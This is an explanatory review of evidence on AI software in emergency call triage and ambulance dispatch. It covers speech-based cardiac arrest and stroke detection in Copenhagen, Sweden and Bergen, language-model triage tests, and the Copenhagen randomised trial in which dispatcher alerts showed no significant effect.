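# AI in Emergency Call Triage and Ambulance Dispatch: Evidence from Deployed Systems

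## How emergency calls are triaged and where AI enters

Emergency medical dispatchers answer calls for an ambulance, question the caller, prioritise each call by urgency, then decide what help to send and send it. They often talk the caller through first aid until the crew arrives. Some centres split the job between a call-taker and a dispatcher. Either way, staff must work quickly from what they hear on the phone, usually from a caller with no medical training.

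Several emergency services have introduced artificial intelligence into call handling. Copenhagen has tested software that analyses live calls for signs of cardiac arrest, Seattle has software that suggests which callers could go to a nurse line, and New Orleans has software that answers some calls itself. How these tools can help depends on how a call runs without them and where in the call people tend to make mistakes.

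### From pickup to ambulance

In Denmark, for example, a caller who dials 112 first reaches a general call centre, where an operator locates the address and works out whether the call is for the police, the fire service or an ambulance. Medical calls then go to a regional dispatch centre, which confirms the address again (Hardeland, Claesson and colleagues, 2021, *Description of call handling in emergency medical dispatch centres in Scandinavia*). An ambulance needs a destination before it can leave, even if the illness is still poorly described. Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?*, timed 200 Scottish calls and found that dispatchers needed a median of 36 seconds to get the location, phone number and other details required to send a crew.

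The dispatcher next asks about the medical problem. *Why and when citizens call for emergency help* (Møller, Ersbøll and colleagues, 2015) describes the routine in Copenhagen, where the dispatcher asks what the problem is and whether the patient is awake and breathing normally. If the answers suggest that the heart has stopped, the dispatcher immediately gives instructions for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which means chest compressions, sometimes with rescue breaths. Otherwise the dispatcher picks one of 38 categories, such as chest pain or accidents, and asks that category's follow-up questions.

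The answers lead to a priority from A to E. Level A is for a possible threat to life, and the ambulance uses lights and siren. Level B is for an acute problem, and the ambulance travels without them. Level C is for patients who can wait but need observation on the way, D is for transport only, and E is for advice or a referral to a general practitioner. The dispatch software then suggests a standard response, although dispatchers can skip the flowchart and assign a response directly, for instance when the caller hangs up.

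Dispatchers can assign a priority without a diagnosis. Møller and colleagues found that dispatchers filed 19% of 167,635 Copenhagen calls from 2011 to 2013 under "unclear problem", the most common category, and still gave 15% of these level A. They also cite an earlier review of patients who died on the day of an emergency call, which identified 18 potentially preventable deaths. Dispatchers had filed the calls for seven of them under "unclear problem".

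The next step is to choose which unit to send. In Copenhagen the options include an ordinary ambulance crew, a paramedic, and an emergency physician who travels by road or helicopter. *Medical dispatchers' perception of the interaction with the caller during emergency calls* reports that a nurse or paramedic there makes the medical decision and a "technical dispatcher" sends the unit. Software built for one of these two people may not reach the other.

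While the ambulance is on its way, the nurse or paramedic may stay on the line. In a cardiac arrest, this is when a bystander can give chest compressions on telephone instructions, known as dispatcher-assisted CPR. Farquharson and colleagues divide this into two tasks. Bystanders took a median of 40 seconds to get the patient flat on the floor after being told to, and in one call took more than 11 minutes. Once told to begin compressions, they took another 50 seconds to start. The median time from the dispatcher identifying the arrest to the first compression was 151 seconds.

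### Scripts and criteria

One of the two main ways dispatch centres set priorities is a scripted protocol, in which the dispatcher reads out fixed questions and software converts the answers into a code. The best-known is the Medical Priority Dispatch System, which Bohm and Kurland's 2018 review, *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, associates mainly with English-speaking countries. *Nine golden codes*, a study of helicopter dispatch in the East of England, gives the example 09-E-01, where "09" stands for cardiac or respiratory arrest, "E" for the level of response and "01" for a patient who is not breathing at all. The letters can't be compared directly across countries, since E calls out multiple units at speed in this system but means no ambulance in Denmark.

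Criteria-based dispatch, common in the Nordic countries and elsewhere in Europe, gives dispatchers a list of signs that justify each priority, but they rely on experience to conduct the interview. The Danish index is one example. This approach suits centres with clinical staff. In Copenhagen in 2016, about 70% of dispatchers were nurses and the rest were paramedics, all with six weeks of extra training. Western Australia, which uses the scripted system, requires no clinical qualification. But the type of system doesn't always match the staffing. Stockholm also used criteria in 2016, and only a fifth of its dispatchers were nurses.

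Nobody has shown that one approach is better. Bohm and Kurland found 18 studies of dispatch accuracy, too different to pool, and rated the evidence as low or very low overall. It is also unclear how much following the protocol closely helps. In *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, a review of 32 studies, Kirby, Voss and colleagues (2021) report that several research teams blame missed cardiac arrests on questions that dispatchers left out. But a Finnish team found that dispatchers followed the protocol on consciousness and breathing in only 52% of cases, and recognised no more arrests when they did. Because the accuracy of current practice is poorly measured, it is hard to establish whether any AI tool improves on it.

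### Why cardiac arrest is the hard case

In an out-of-hospital cardiac arrest (hereafter "cardiac arrest"), the heart stops pumping outside a hospital. Most research on AI in dispatch concerns this emergency, because a few minutes can decide the outcome and the dispatcher can help before any vehicle arrives. *Association Between Delays in Time to Bystander CPR and Survival*, a US study of witnessed arrests, found that the odds of surviving to leave hospital were 9% lower when CPR began after two to three minutes than when it began within one, and 27% lower when it began after four to five. *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?* (Cho and Sohn, 2026) estimates from 80,784 cases in South Korea's national registry that bystander CPR raised the share of patients who survived in good neurological condition by 5.2 percentage points. Both studies are observational,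 and the Korean registry did not record whether a bystander gave CPR in 70% of otherwise eligible cases, so the exact sizes of these effects deserve some caution, though their direction is clear.

The American Heart Association's goal for a high-performing centre is to recognise a cardiac arrest within 60 seconds. In *Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals*, the median time to recognition was 113 seconds, and dispatchers met the goal in a fifth of the recognisable cases.

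Dispatchers fail to recognise some cardiac arrests. Hardeland and colleagues listened to 200 cardiac arrest calls each from Oslo, Stockholm and Copenhagen, all made before anyone had begun CPR. Dispatchers recognised 96% of the arrests in Oslo, 83% in Stockholm and 71% in Copenhagen. Oslo's dispatchers asked whether the patient was breathing normally in 98% of calls, compared with 34% in Copenhagen and 7% in Stockholm. The researchers suspect that asking this question explains much of the gap in recognition. It cannot explain all of it, because Stockholm's dispatchers asked least often but still recognised more arrests than Copenhagen's. Oslo had also given its dispatchers targeted training a year and a half earlier.

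The question about normal breathing is important because many patients gasp for some minutes after the heart stops. This agonal breathing moves little air, but a bystander can mistake it for normal breathing. Dispatchers interviewed for *All sorts of colours of emotions* described callers who insisted that the patient was breathing while the gasps were audible in the background. Callers also rarely give a plain yes or no. Perera, Riou and colleagues (2025), in *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?*, sorted what Western Australian callers said into 23 categories, including "barely", "snoring" and "dead". In 32 calls the caller said at some point that the patient was breathing, and 22 of those patients were in cardiac arrest. The sample contained only calls that dispatchers had coded as arrests, so it leaves out calls in which the dispatcher believed the caller and did not code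 an arrest.

A caller's distress can delay first aid, but it can also help dispatchers recognise a cardiac arrest. Farquharson and colleagues found that upset callers took a median of 65 seconds to get the patient flat, compared with 34 seconds for other callers. But a Taiwanese study in the review by Kirby and colleagues found that dispatchers recognised arrests most often when the caller was hysterical or yelling, and a French team warned that a calm caller can be falsely reassuring.

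Some callers are not with the patient. Alfsen, Møller and colleagues (2015) analysed 21 Copenhagen calls in depth in *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls*. In one, the caller was reporting the collapse of a man in another part of the country, which the man's wife had described by phone. Once dispatchers realised that a caller was not at the scene, they dropped the cardiac arrest questions and sent help based on the description alone. However, the caller was with the patient in nine of the 13 arrests that dispatchers missed. One of those callers answered "I would think so" when asked whether an unconscious man's chest was moving properly.

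### How to count the errors

Suppose that software monitors 10,000 calls, of which 100 concern a cardiac arrest. The numbers below are invented.

| | Cardiac arrest | No cardiac arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software raises an alert | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| No alert | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that the software or a person recognises (80 out of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of other calls correctly left unflagged (9,702 out of 9,900, or 98%). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct (80 out of 278, or 29%). Despite the 98% specificity, a dispatcher using this software would see more than two false alerts for every true one, because cardiac arrests are rare and a 2% error rate on the other 9,900 calls produces 198 false alerts. If only 50 of the 10,000 calls were arrests, the same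 software would have a positive predictive value of 17%.

Real figures follow the same pattern. Bohm and Kurland list a British study of telephone triage for cardiac arrest with a sensitivity of 75.9%, a specificity of 98.6% and a positive predictive value of 26.8%. Perera and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 85%, with 320 confirmed arrests among 375 calls, but they excluded calls in which the caller was not with the patient or described the patient as awake. This removed many of the calls most likely to be false alarms. A positive predictive value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which calls were included.

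Under-triage means giving a patient too low a priority, and over-triage means giving one too high. If the centre in the table sent a siren ambulance to every flagged call and to no others, it would under-triage 20 patients and over-triage 198. *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre* (Dami, Golay and colleagues, 2015) compared dispatch priorities in the Swiss canton of Vaud with the ambulance crews' later assessments. The crews did not judge the patient to be seriously ill in 78% of siren journeys (over-triage), and they did in 4.6% of journeys without a siren (under-triage). Sensitivity was 86%, so about one in seven seriously ill patients got no siren. These are the same patients as the 4.6%, counted as a share of all seriously ill patients instead of all journeys without a siren. Likewise, the 20 missed arrests in the invented example are 20% of all arrests and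 0.2% of unflagged calls.

Dispatch systems are designed to err towards over-triage because a missed emergency can kill. This ties up ambulances on minor cases and, as Bohm and Kurland note, raises the risk of injury to crews. The case for over-triage is stronger for CPR, because compressions do little harm to a patient who does not need them.

### Four jobs for software

AI can enter the process at four points, which differ mainly in who has to act before the output affects a patient.

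The most studied use is the alert, which warns the dispatcher on screen during a call that it may involve a particular emergency. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Puticiu, Pop and colleagues, 2025) covers several such systems for cardiac arrest, including the one in Copenhagen's randomised trial. An alert helps only if the dispatcher acts on it, by asking again about breathing or starting CPR instructions, so even an accurate alert can fail to save anyone. Alerts could also do harm if dispatchers came to treat a screen with no warning as evidence that nothing was wrong.

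A risk score estimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate. Dispatchers can use it after the call, when more patients are waiting than there are ambulances, to decide who goes first. If they disregard it, they order patients by priority code and their own judgement, as before. Unlike raising an alarm, moving one patient up the queue moves another down, so an inaccurate score can harm a patient about whom the software raised no concern.

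Seattle's software shows the dispatcher a prompt, an on-screen suggestion for handling the call, which in this case is to transfer the caller to a nurse line. The dispatcher decides whether to follow it. An ambulance makes an unnecessary trip if the dispatcher ignores a good prompt. Accepting a bad one results in under-triage, where a seriously ill person who needs an ambulance is talking to a nurse instead. The nurse is then the next person who can catch the mistake and escalate the case, which means passing it to someone with more authority, information or skill.

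A voice agent, such as the one in New Orleans, speaks directly with the caller and asks its questions without needing anyone's approval. A dispatcher hears the caller only if there is a handoff, the transfer of a live case between software and a person. If the agent fails to escalate a call, the caller is left talking to software, whereas a caller whose dispatcher overlooks an alert still has a person on the line. Whoever sets up the agent has to decide in advance which words, sounds or silences should bring in a person. Callers will be as vague with the software as they are with a nurse, for example by describing a dying man as "sort of breathing".

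## What tests on recorded calls show

Researchers usually test alert software first on recordings of old calls. They link each call to a hospital or registry record, count how many emergencies the software flags, and compare this with what the dispatcher did at the time. This puts no patient at risk, and a year of recordings from one city can include hundreds of cardiac arrests. The software has generally recognised more cardiac arrests and strokes than the dispatchers did. But the dispatchers never saw its output, so these tests cannot measure how well they do with its help.

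### From sound to alert

Most of these systems turn speech into text and then classify the text. *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls* (Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps in detail for a stroke model that reuses the speech recogniser from Copenhagen's cardiac arrest project.

The software converts the audio into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. A neural network uses the spectrogram to estimate how likely each letter of the Danish alphabet is at each point. A decoder then picks the most likely letters and combines them into a transcript. The network learned to do this from 3,811 hand-transcribed emergency calls, totaling 173 hours of speech.

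Some transcription errors are harmless, such as a missing "uh", but a missing "haemorrhage" can hide a stroke. Data protection rules stopped the team from transcribing helpline calls by hand, so they could not measure the speech recogniser's error rate. Instead, they judged it by how well the whole system found strokes. Whisper, a general-purpose recogniser from OpenAI, did slightly worse than the one trained on Danish emergency calls.

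Next, a classifier lists the words and short runs of words or letters that occur in the transcript. The list loses most of the word order, although it can keep a phrase such as "not breathing". Five small neural networks each turn the list into a score between 0 and 1, and the system combines the scores. The team also tried more elaborate networks, including a Danish language model, and found no significant improvement. They suspect that the data contained too few strokes for a complex model to learn from.

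A transcript also leaves out the caller's tone of voice. *BLS 2102 Optimization of DA-Recognition of OHCA Data Table* (2024), an evidence summary from the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation, describes a French study that trained models on the acoustic features of 820 calls. The best model would score a cardiac arrest call higher than a non-arrest call about 75% of the time.

Finally, the software compares the score with a threshold the designers have set. On a live call, it repeats the whole process as the conversation goes on. In an invented example, the score might be 0.1 when a caller says her husband has fallen, 0.4 when she adds that he won't wake up, and 0.8 when she describes his breathing as strange. With a threshold of 0.7, the alert appears at the third remark. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would trigger the alert at the second remark, but also for many people who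 had only fainted.

According to *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on whether clinical software should give reasons for its output, Copenhagen's system analyses the dispatcher's questions as well as the caller's answers. A dispatcher who asks good questions therefore gives the software more useful information, and one who already suspects a cardiac arrest may reveal that suspicion through the questions.

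### Cardiac arrest in Copenhagen and Sweden

The best-known test predates the widespread use of large language models. In *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019) ran software from the Danish company Corti on 108,607 calls to Copenhagen's dispatch centre in 2014, 918 of them about a cardiac arrest. They left out arrests that happened in front of an ambulance crew and those in which someone had started CPR before calling, since these gave the dispatcher nothing to recognise. They did not test the software on any recording it had trained on.

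The software had a sensitivity of 84.1%, compared with 72.5% for the dispatchers. Its specificity was lower, at 97.3% against 98.8%, which meant roughly 2,900 false alarms in the year, compared with 1,350 for the dispatchers. Only 21% of the software's warnings were correct, compared with 33% of the dispatchers' suspicions. The researchers found the dispatchers' false alarms by searching the call logs for terms such as "CPR" and "lifeless", so they will have missed any suspicion that a dispatcher did not write down.

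The software was also faster, recognising the arrest in a median of 44 seconds against 54. That ten-second gain is small compared with the 151 seconds that Farquharson and colleagues measured in Scotland between recognition and the first compression. In calls where both recognised the arrest, the mean gain was larger, at 26 seconds, because the software tended to save the most time in the slowest calls.

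Corti's staff built the model and ran it on the recordings, then sent the predictions back to the researchers for analysis. Blomberg and colleagues state that the company had no influence on the study's design, results or conclusions. Two foundations paid for the work.

Fredrik Byrsell and colleagues published a similar Swedish test in 2021, which Byrsell also discusses in *Race against time* (2024), a doctoral thesis on how dispatch centres handle cardiac arrest. According to ILCOR's summary, the team trained a neural network on 3,944 cardiac arrest calls and 39,888 others, then tested it on 851 cardiac arrest calls and 85,205 others from 2018. The software recognised 36% of the arrests within the first minute, compared with 25% for dispatchers, and its median recognition time was 72 seconds, compared with 94. Over the whole call, the rates were similar, at 86% for the software and 84% for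 dispatchers.

The Swedish team also tested the software at different false-positive settings. M3 India's *Machine learning can support dispatchers* (2021), a summary of the paper for doctors, explains that these settings make the software more or less likely to flag a call as a cardiac arrest. A sensitivity figure therefore applies to one setting, and is hard to judge without the false-alarm rate at that setting.

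The table shows how far the software and the dispatchers recognised the same arrests.

| Who recognised the arrest | Copenhagen | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 655 | 677 |
| Software only | 117 | 52 |
| Dispatcher only | 10 | 38 |
| Neither | 136 | 84 |
| Total | 918 | 851 |

The software evidently has trouble with the calls that dispatchers find hard. In Copenhagen it recognised almost every cardiac arrest that the dispatchers had recognised, but fewer than half of the 253 they had missed. In Sweden it found 52 of the 136 that dispatchers had missed.

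The overlap may also arise because the recordings include the dispatcher's response to the arrest. Once a dispatcher recognises an arrest, the rest of the call is likely to be full of CPR instructions. The Copenhagen sensitivity figure of 84.1% is based on the software's classification at the end of the recording, after it has processed those instructions, so it partly measures the dispatchers' own work. This can't explain the whole result, since the software was usually quicker than the dispatcher and flagged 117 arrests that the dispatcher never recognised.

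The software's performance also depended on the dispatcher's questions. It recognised 88% of the arrests in which the Copenhagen dispatcher had brought up the patient's breathing, but 28 of the 62 (45%) in which the dispatcher had not. It still did better than the dispatchers, who recognised 20 of those 62. Of the 44 arrests in which the caller could not get to the patient, the software recognised 19 and the dispatchers recognised 11.

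The software's benefit seems to depend on where local dispatchers are weak. In Sweden, where dispatchers eventually recognised most cardiac arrests but took a long time, the software mainly saved time. Copenhagen's dispatchers were faster but missed more arrests, and the software mainly found additional ones. Two Scandinavian tests are a narrow basis for predicting results elsewhere, and there is little other research. The review by Puticiu and colleagues includes only three studies of AI for recognising cardiac arrest or speeding up the emergency response.

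### Stroke

In a stroke, a clot or a bleed damages part of the brain. Doctors can treat many clots with a drug that dissolves them (thrombolysis), but only within about four and a half hours of the first symptoms. The dispatcher's main task is to recognise the stroke and send an ambulance quickly.

Wenstrup and colleagues tested their model on 344,030 calls made in 2021 to Copenhagen's 1813 medical helpline, including 757 that concerned a stroke. The helpline is for problems that are not life-threatening but cannot wait for a general practitioner, so strokes are rare there and often atypical. The team had trained the model on calls from earlier years, which made the test stricter than one that mixes training and test calls from the same period.

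The software did better than the helpline's call-takers on both main measures, sensitivity (63.0% against 52.7%) and positive predictive value (24.9% against 17.1%). Over the year, it would have found about 78 more strokes and raised about 500 fewer false alarms. The researchers calculate that a lower threshold could raise sensitivity to around 73% while keeping the positive predictive value above the call-takers'.

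However, the main result covers only calls for which the call-taker had recorded a diagnostic category, because the team could not score the call-takers on the rest. The other 231,009 helpline calls that year included 679 strokes, nearly half of all the strokes. The software's sensitivity on those calls was 48.3%.

The software also seems to have learned partly from the call-takers' reactions. To find out which words most affected its score, the researchers deleted one word at a time from the transcripts and measured how much the score changed. The most influential word was "ambulance", which appeared in 1,680 of the 1,897 calls that the software classified as strokes. "Blood clot", "left", "right" and "double vision" came next. The helpline rarely sends ambulances, so by the time someone mentions one, the call-taker has often already decided the case is serious. A warning that appears only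 after that may come too late to change anything, and the study did not measure how early in a call the software could have identified a stroke.

Several of the researchers have a stake in the technology. Corti is among the authors' affiliations, and two authors, Lasse Borgholt and Lars Maaløe, helped create the company's cardiac arrest model.

In *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026) describe a system in Bergen, Norway, that combines a model of the call with a model of the patient's records. The first model classifies a transcript from a version of Whisper that the team had adapted to emergency calls. The second uses the patient's hospital history and prescriptions, which a dispatch centre could retrieve during a call through the patient's national identity number. On 2,980 calls, 684 of them about strokes, the combined system had a sensitivity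 of 80.6%, a specificity of 79.6% and a positive predictive value of 54.1%.

These figures can't be fairly compared with the Danish ones, although they look better and the researchers cautiously suggest that the extra data may help. Strokes made up 23% of the Norwegian sample because the team had deliberately added them. If strokes were 1% of calls, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 4%, or 25 false alarms for every stroke found. The Norwegian software also flagged one in five of the calls that were not strokes, compared with about one in 240 for the Danish software, and flagging so many more calls will naturally catch more strokes.

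Another weakness of the sample is that about half of the stroke calls came from 2019, while all the calls without a stroke came from 2022. The software might have picked up a difference between the years unrelated to illness, although Bergen's call-handling procedures had not changed. The researchers tested the system only by splitting this dataset and used no calls from another centre.

Medical records may help the software recognise strokes that dispatchers miss. In a subgroup of 14 such strokes in Bergen, it recognised six from the call alone and nine with the records. It also ruled out a stroke in nine of 41 cases where dispatchers had wrongly suspected one. The researchers warn against reading much into such small numbers.

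Researchers studying Norwegian calls chose not to compare the software's overall performance with the dispatchers', because they had found the usual way of scoring dispatchers to be unfair. The dispatchers' sensitivity for stroke was 63.4% when judged only by the code they selected, but 76.8% under a revised method that looked beyond the code. This 13-point difference is larger than the software's ten-point lead in the Danish study, which counted a stroke as recognised only if the call-taker had chosen the stroke category and sent a suitable ambulance. Some of the Danish software's advantage could therefore come from undercounting the strokes that call-takers had suspected.

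### Language models on notes and simulated calls

Some newer studies use large language models, but test them on written notes or simulated conversations. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) built a system for nurse telephone lines using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It reads the note a nurse writes during a call, chooses one of 314 clinical guidelines, and answers that guideline's yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient is vomiting blood. The questions run from the most urgent to the least, and the first "yes" determines the recommendation, from calling an ambulance to care at home. The language model never picks the level of urgency itself, so a nurse can trace each recommendation to one question.

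On 566 test notes, the system gave the correct recommendation 95% of the time. The same language model without the guidelines was correct 47% of the time and over-triaged 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the full system. On a subset of 50 notes, the system scored 98% and a panel of five expert nurses scored 94.4%.

The test favoured the system because the patients were fictional. A language model drafted the notes, and editors at LaGrange Medical Software, which owns the guidelines, revised them so that each tested one guideline question. The results therefore show that the system can apply a guideline to a case written to fit it. The authors also have a commercial connection to the product, as their company, Vstorm, is LaGrange's software development partner.

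The system treats anything the note doesn't mention as absent. This is reasonable if a nurse has already asked the right questions, but on a live call it would treat a question nobody had asked as if the answer were "no". In the Copenhagen recordings, dispatchers did not ask about breathing in 62 of the cardiac arrests.

*DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) simulated whole calls, using language models as both caller and dispatcher and basing the patients on US hospital records. Four physicians reviewed 100 of the simulated calls and judged that the software dispatcher had contacted the correct other service in 94% and given advice in 91%. The researchers, who work at universities and research institutes, propose the system for training dispatchers and testing protocols, and eventually as a basis for live decision support.

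Training seems the more realistic use for now. The simulated caller and dispatcher drew on the same clinical facts, and the team modelled the speech of both on the same five real emergency calls. This made the simulated dispatcher's job easier than that of a person listening to a stranger who mistakes gasping for breathing. High ratings from physicians under these conditions cannot establish how many real emergencies the software would recognise.

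### What changes when a dispatcher sees the warning

Because a recorded conversation can't change in response to an alert, tests on recordings cannot show whether alerts would help more patients receive CPR or survive. On a live call, a warning after 40 seconds might lead the dispatcher to ask about breathing again, and the answer would then change the software's next score. The warning might also interrupt a dispatcher who was about to ask the same question, or draw attention away from another emergency.

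Tests on recorded calls can at best show the maximum share of cardiac arrests that dispatchers could recognise with AI warnings. If Copenhagen's dispatchers had acted on every correct warning and still caught every arrest they recognised unaided, they would have recognised 782 of the 918 arrests, or 85%. The same calculation for Sweden gives 90%. To reach these figures, dispatchers would have to pick out the correct warnings from a much larger number of false ones while talking to a caller who may be insisting that the patient is breathing.

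The warnings would also have to come in time. Of the 117 Copenhagen arrests that only the software recognised, 112 had a record of whether the call ended before the ambulance arrived, and in 108 it did. A warning near the end of such a call would help only if the dispatcher stayed on the line or phoned back. Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge that a result at the end of the call is less useful than one during it. A live system that alerts the first time the score crosses the threshold would also raise some false alarms in calls where the score later fell, so specificity measured at the end of calls may overstate that of a live system.

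Wenstrup and colleagues tried to get closer to live use by simulating call-takers who followed fixed rules, such as changing their assessment to stroke whenever the software suspected one. They stress that no real service could work this way and treat the results only as a rough guide for a future trial.

Scholz, Collatz-Christensen and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in Emergency Medical Services dispatching*, state that speech recognition software can increase the recognition of cardiac arrest by 16%, and use this figure to predict the software's effect on stroke. The figure comes from the 2019 Copenhagen study, in which software working alone had a sensitivity of 84.1% and dispatchers working alone had 72.5%, a relative difference of 16%. This comparison does not show that dispatchers improved by that amount. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine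 Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, had already tested the same model on live calls and found no significant increase in recognition.

Scholz and colleagues multiplied Copenhagen's stroke detection rate of 52.75% by this ratio to get 61.19%. Across 9,049 stroke patients from 2016 to 2018, that would mean 764 more strokes detected. The result depends heavily on which study supplies the ratio. In the Swedish cardiac arrest study, the software recognised 729 arrests and the dispatchers 715, and using that ratio instead gives about 93 more strokes. The method also leaves out false alarms, which would send ambulances to people without a stroke.

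Finally, the researchers predicted how treatment would change. They assumed that newly detected patients would receive each treatment as often as those whom dispatchers had already detected, and concluded that thrombolysis would rise by 5% among patients who called in time. But strokes that are easy to recognise by phone may also be easier for a hospital to diagnose and treat, so the patients whom dispatchers missed might have received thrombolysis less often, even if an ambulance had come promptly. Using the same method, the researchers predicted that endovascular treatment would fall by 14% and surgical treatment by 16%. They advise caution about these two results because so few patients had either treatment.

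## The Copenhagen randomised trial of cardiac arrest alerts

From September 2018 to December 2019, Copenhagen's dispatch centre ran the software from the 2019 study of recordings on live emergency calls. Dispatchers saw an alert on a randomly chosen subset of the calls that the software flagged as possible cardiac arrests. Blomberg and colleagues found that dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The alerts also made no clear difference to how quickly dispatchers recognised an arrest or how often they gave CPR instructions.

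The software did about as well on live calls as it had on recordings. The calls it processed included 1,110 cardiac arrests, of which it flagged 85.0% and dispatchers recognised 77.5%. Its specificity was 97.4%, compared with 99.6% for dispatchers. The explanation for the result must therefore be how dispatchers responded to the alerts and how many arrests the alerts could have helped them recognise.

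### How the trial worked

The idea for the software came from meetings in early 2016 between Corti and the region's ambulance service. Den Præhospitale Virksomhed's *Kunstig intelligens, stemmegenkelse og perspektiver i sundhedsvæsenet* (2017), a presentation by that service, says that its researchers had just reviewed 1,300 cardiac arrest calls to learn what the missed ones had in common, and that Corti had software that could find patterns in speech. The service estimated that neither the caller nor the dispatcher recognised about 230 of the region's 1,300 cardiac arrests a year. In the presentation's sample call, a caller describes a man gasping and making a sound like snoring. The software puts the probability of a "heart attack" at over 90% and suggests starting chest compressions.

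The alert in the trial read "Suspect cardiac arrest", according to *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry. The software updated its estimate every second. The alert stood out on the dispatcher's main screen but did not block other work. Dispatchers could ignore it, but if they accepted it, they were to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

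In about half of the flagged calls, the system recorded the alert but did not show it to the dispatcher. Both groups therefore consisted of calls that the software had flagged, which made the comparison fair. Comparing flagged arrests with unflagged ones would have revealed little about the effect of the alerts, because dispatchers also find the unflagged ones harder to recognise.

The researchers describe the trial as double-masked, although dispatchers could see the alerts. When no alert appeared, the dispatcher could not tell whether the software had suppressed one, had not identified a suspected arrest or had stopped running. The reviewers who later listened to the recordings to note when the dispatcher recognised the arrest did not know which group each call belonged to.

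The centre received 226,130 calls during the trial, and the software processed 169,049 of them. It flagged 5,847, of which 5,242 were randomised. Calls did not qualify if the alert appeared only after the dispatcher had put the caller on hold to consult a physician. The researchers checked the flagged calls against the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry and removed 4,283 false alerts. They removed another 305 calls for other reasons, such as repeat calls or calls where someone had already started CPR. This left 654 confirmed arrests, 318 with the alert shown and 336 with it suppressed.

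### What changed when dispatchers saw the alert

The table gives the main results, with average times converted from minutes to seconds.

| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert suppressed (336 arrests) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) | .15 |
| Time to the alert | 83 seconds | 80 seconds | .60 |
| Time to recognition | 103 seconds | 102 seconds | .90 |
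| Dispatcher gave CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) | .47 |
| Time to CPR instructions | 151 seconds | 149 seconds | .82 |

The recognition rate with alerts is 93.1% in the paper's text but 93.7% in its results table. The first figure matches 296 out of 318 calls. The second would match 296 out of 316, so the table may leave out two calls. The reported P value does not quite fit the counts in the text, for which a standard chi-squared test gives about .23. Using 296 out of 316 instead gives about .13. None of the three P values is statistically significant, so the discrepancies do not affect the conclusion.

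Dispatchers missed 6.9% of cardiac arrests with the alert and 9.5% without it, a difference of 2.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval calculated here from the published counts runs from an improvement of 6.8 points to a worsening of 1.6. A 10-point improvement is therefore implausible, but the trial does not show that the alerts had no effect. A similar calculation for the relative change gives a range from 57% fewer missed arrests to 22% more.

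The timing is stronger evidence that the alerts had little influence. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when it was suppressed. If many dispatchers had been acting on the alert, the first interval should have been much shorter than the second, so most seem to have reached their own conclusion.

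Dispatchers also did not always give CPR instructions after recognising an arrest. Assuming they gave instructions only for arrests they had recognised, they gave none in 186 of the 600 recognised arrests (31%), more than three times the 54 arrests they missed. The 25 callers who could not reach the patient could not have used instructions, and the 165 who worked in health care may not have needed them. Even so, there may have been more to gain from helping dispatchers after they had recognised an arrest than from helping them recognise it.

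### How much room there was to improve

Without alerts, dispatchers recognised 90.5% of cardiac arrests, missing 32 of 336. Alerts could therefore raise the recognition rate by at most 9.5 percentage points, but the researchers had chosen their sample size assuming a 10-point difference.

The researchers based their assumed 10-point gain on the gap between the software and the dispatchers in the earlier study, which covered all the arrests in a year of calls. The trial included only arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers had recognised 85% of those unaided in the 2014 recordings. A 10-point gain over that rate would have required the alerts to help dispatchers recognise about two-thirds of the arrests they would otherwise have missed.

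This overlap between the software and the dispatchers also greatly reduced the number of patients the software could help. The ambulance service had hoped to reduce the number of unrecognised arrests, which was about 230 a year. At the rates in the trial, the software would have flagged only about 60 arrests a year that dispatchers would otherwise have missed, even with no downtime. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the trial excluded some types of call and dispatchers may have improved since 2017, but much of the difference probably reflects arrests that neither the software nor the dispatcher could recognise from the conversation.

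However, limited room to improve cannot fully explain the result. At the rate seen without alerts, dispatchers would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests in the alert group. They missed 22, so the alerts may have helped them recognise about eight more, though chance could also explain the difference. If dispatchers had recognised all 318, the trial would almost certainly have detected the improvement.

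The trial was less able to detect a moderate effect. It ended with 654 arrests, short of its target of 712, even though the researchers had extended it. If the alerts had truly halved the share of missed arrests, the chance of a statistically significant result would have been about two in three. A standard calculation suggests that a trial would need around 1,740 arrests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as small as 2.6 points. Copenhagen would have needed about seven years to collect them at the trial's pace.

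### Why dispatchers may have ignored alerts

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. The 22 missed arrests support this, because in each one the software raised an alert and the dispatcher still did not recognise the arrest. The other 296 are harder to interpret. The dispatcher may have followed the alert, or may have recognised the arrest independently before or after the alert appeared. The system recorded which alerts dispatchers accepted, but the paper does not report how many.

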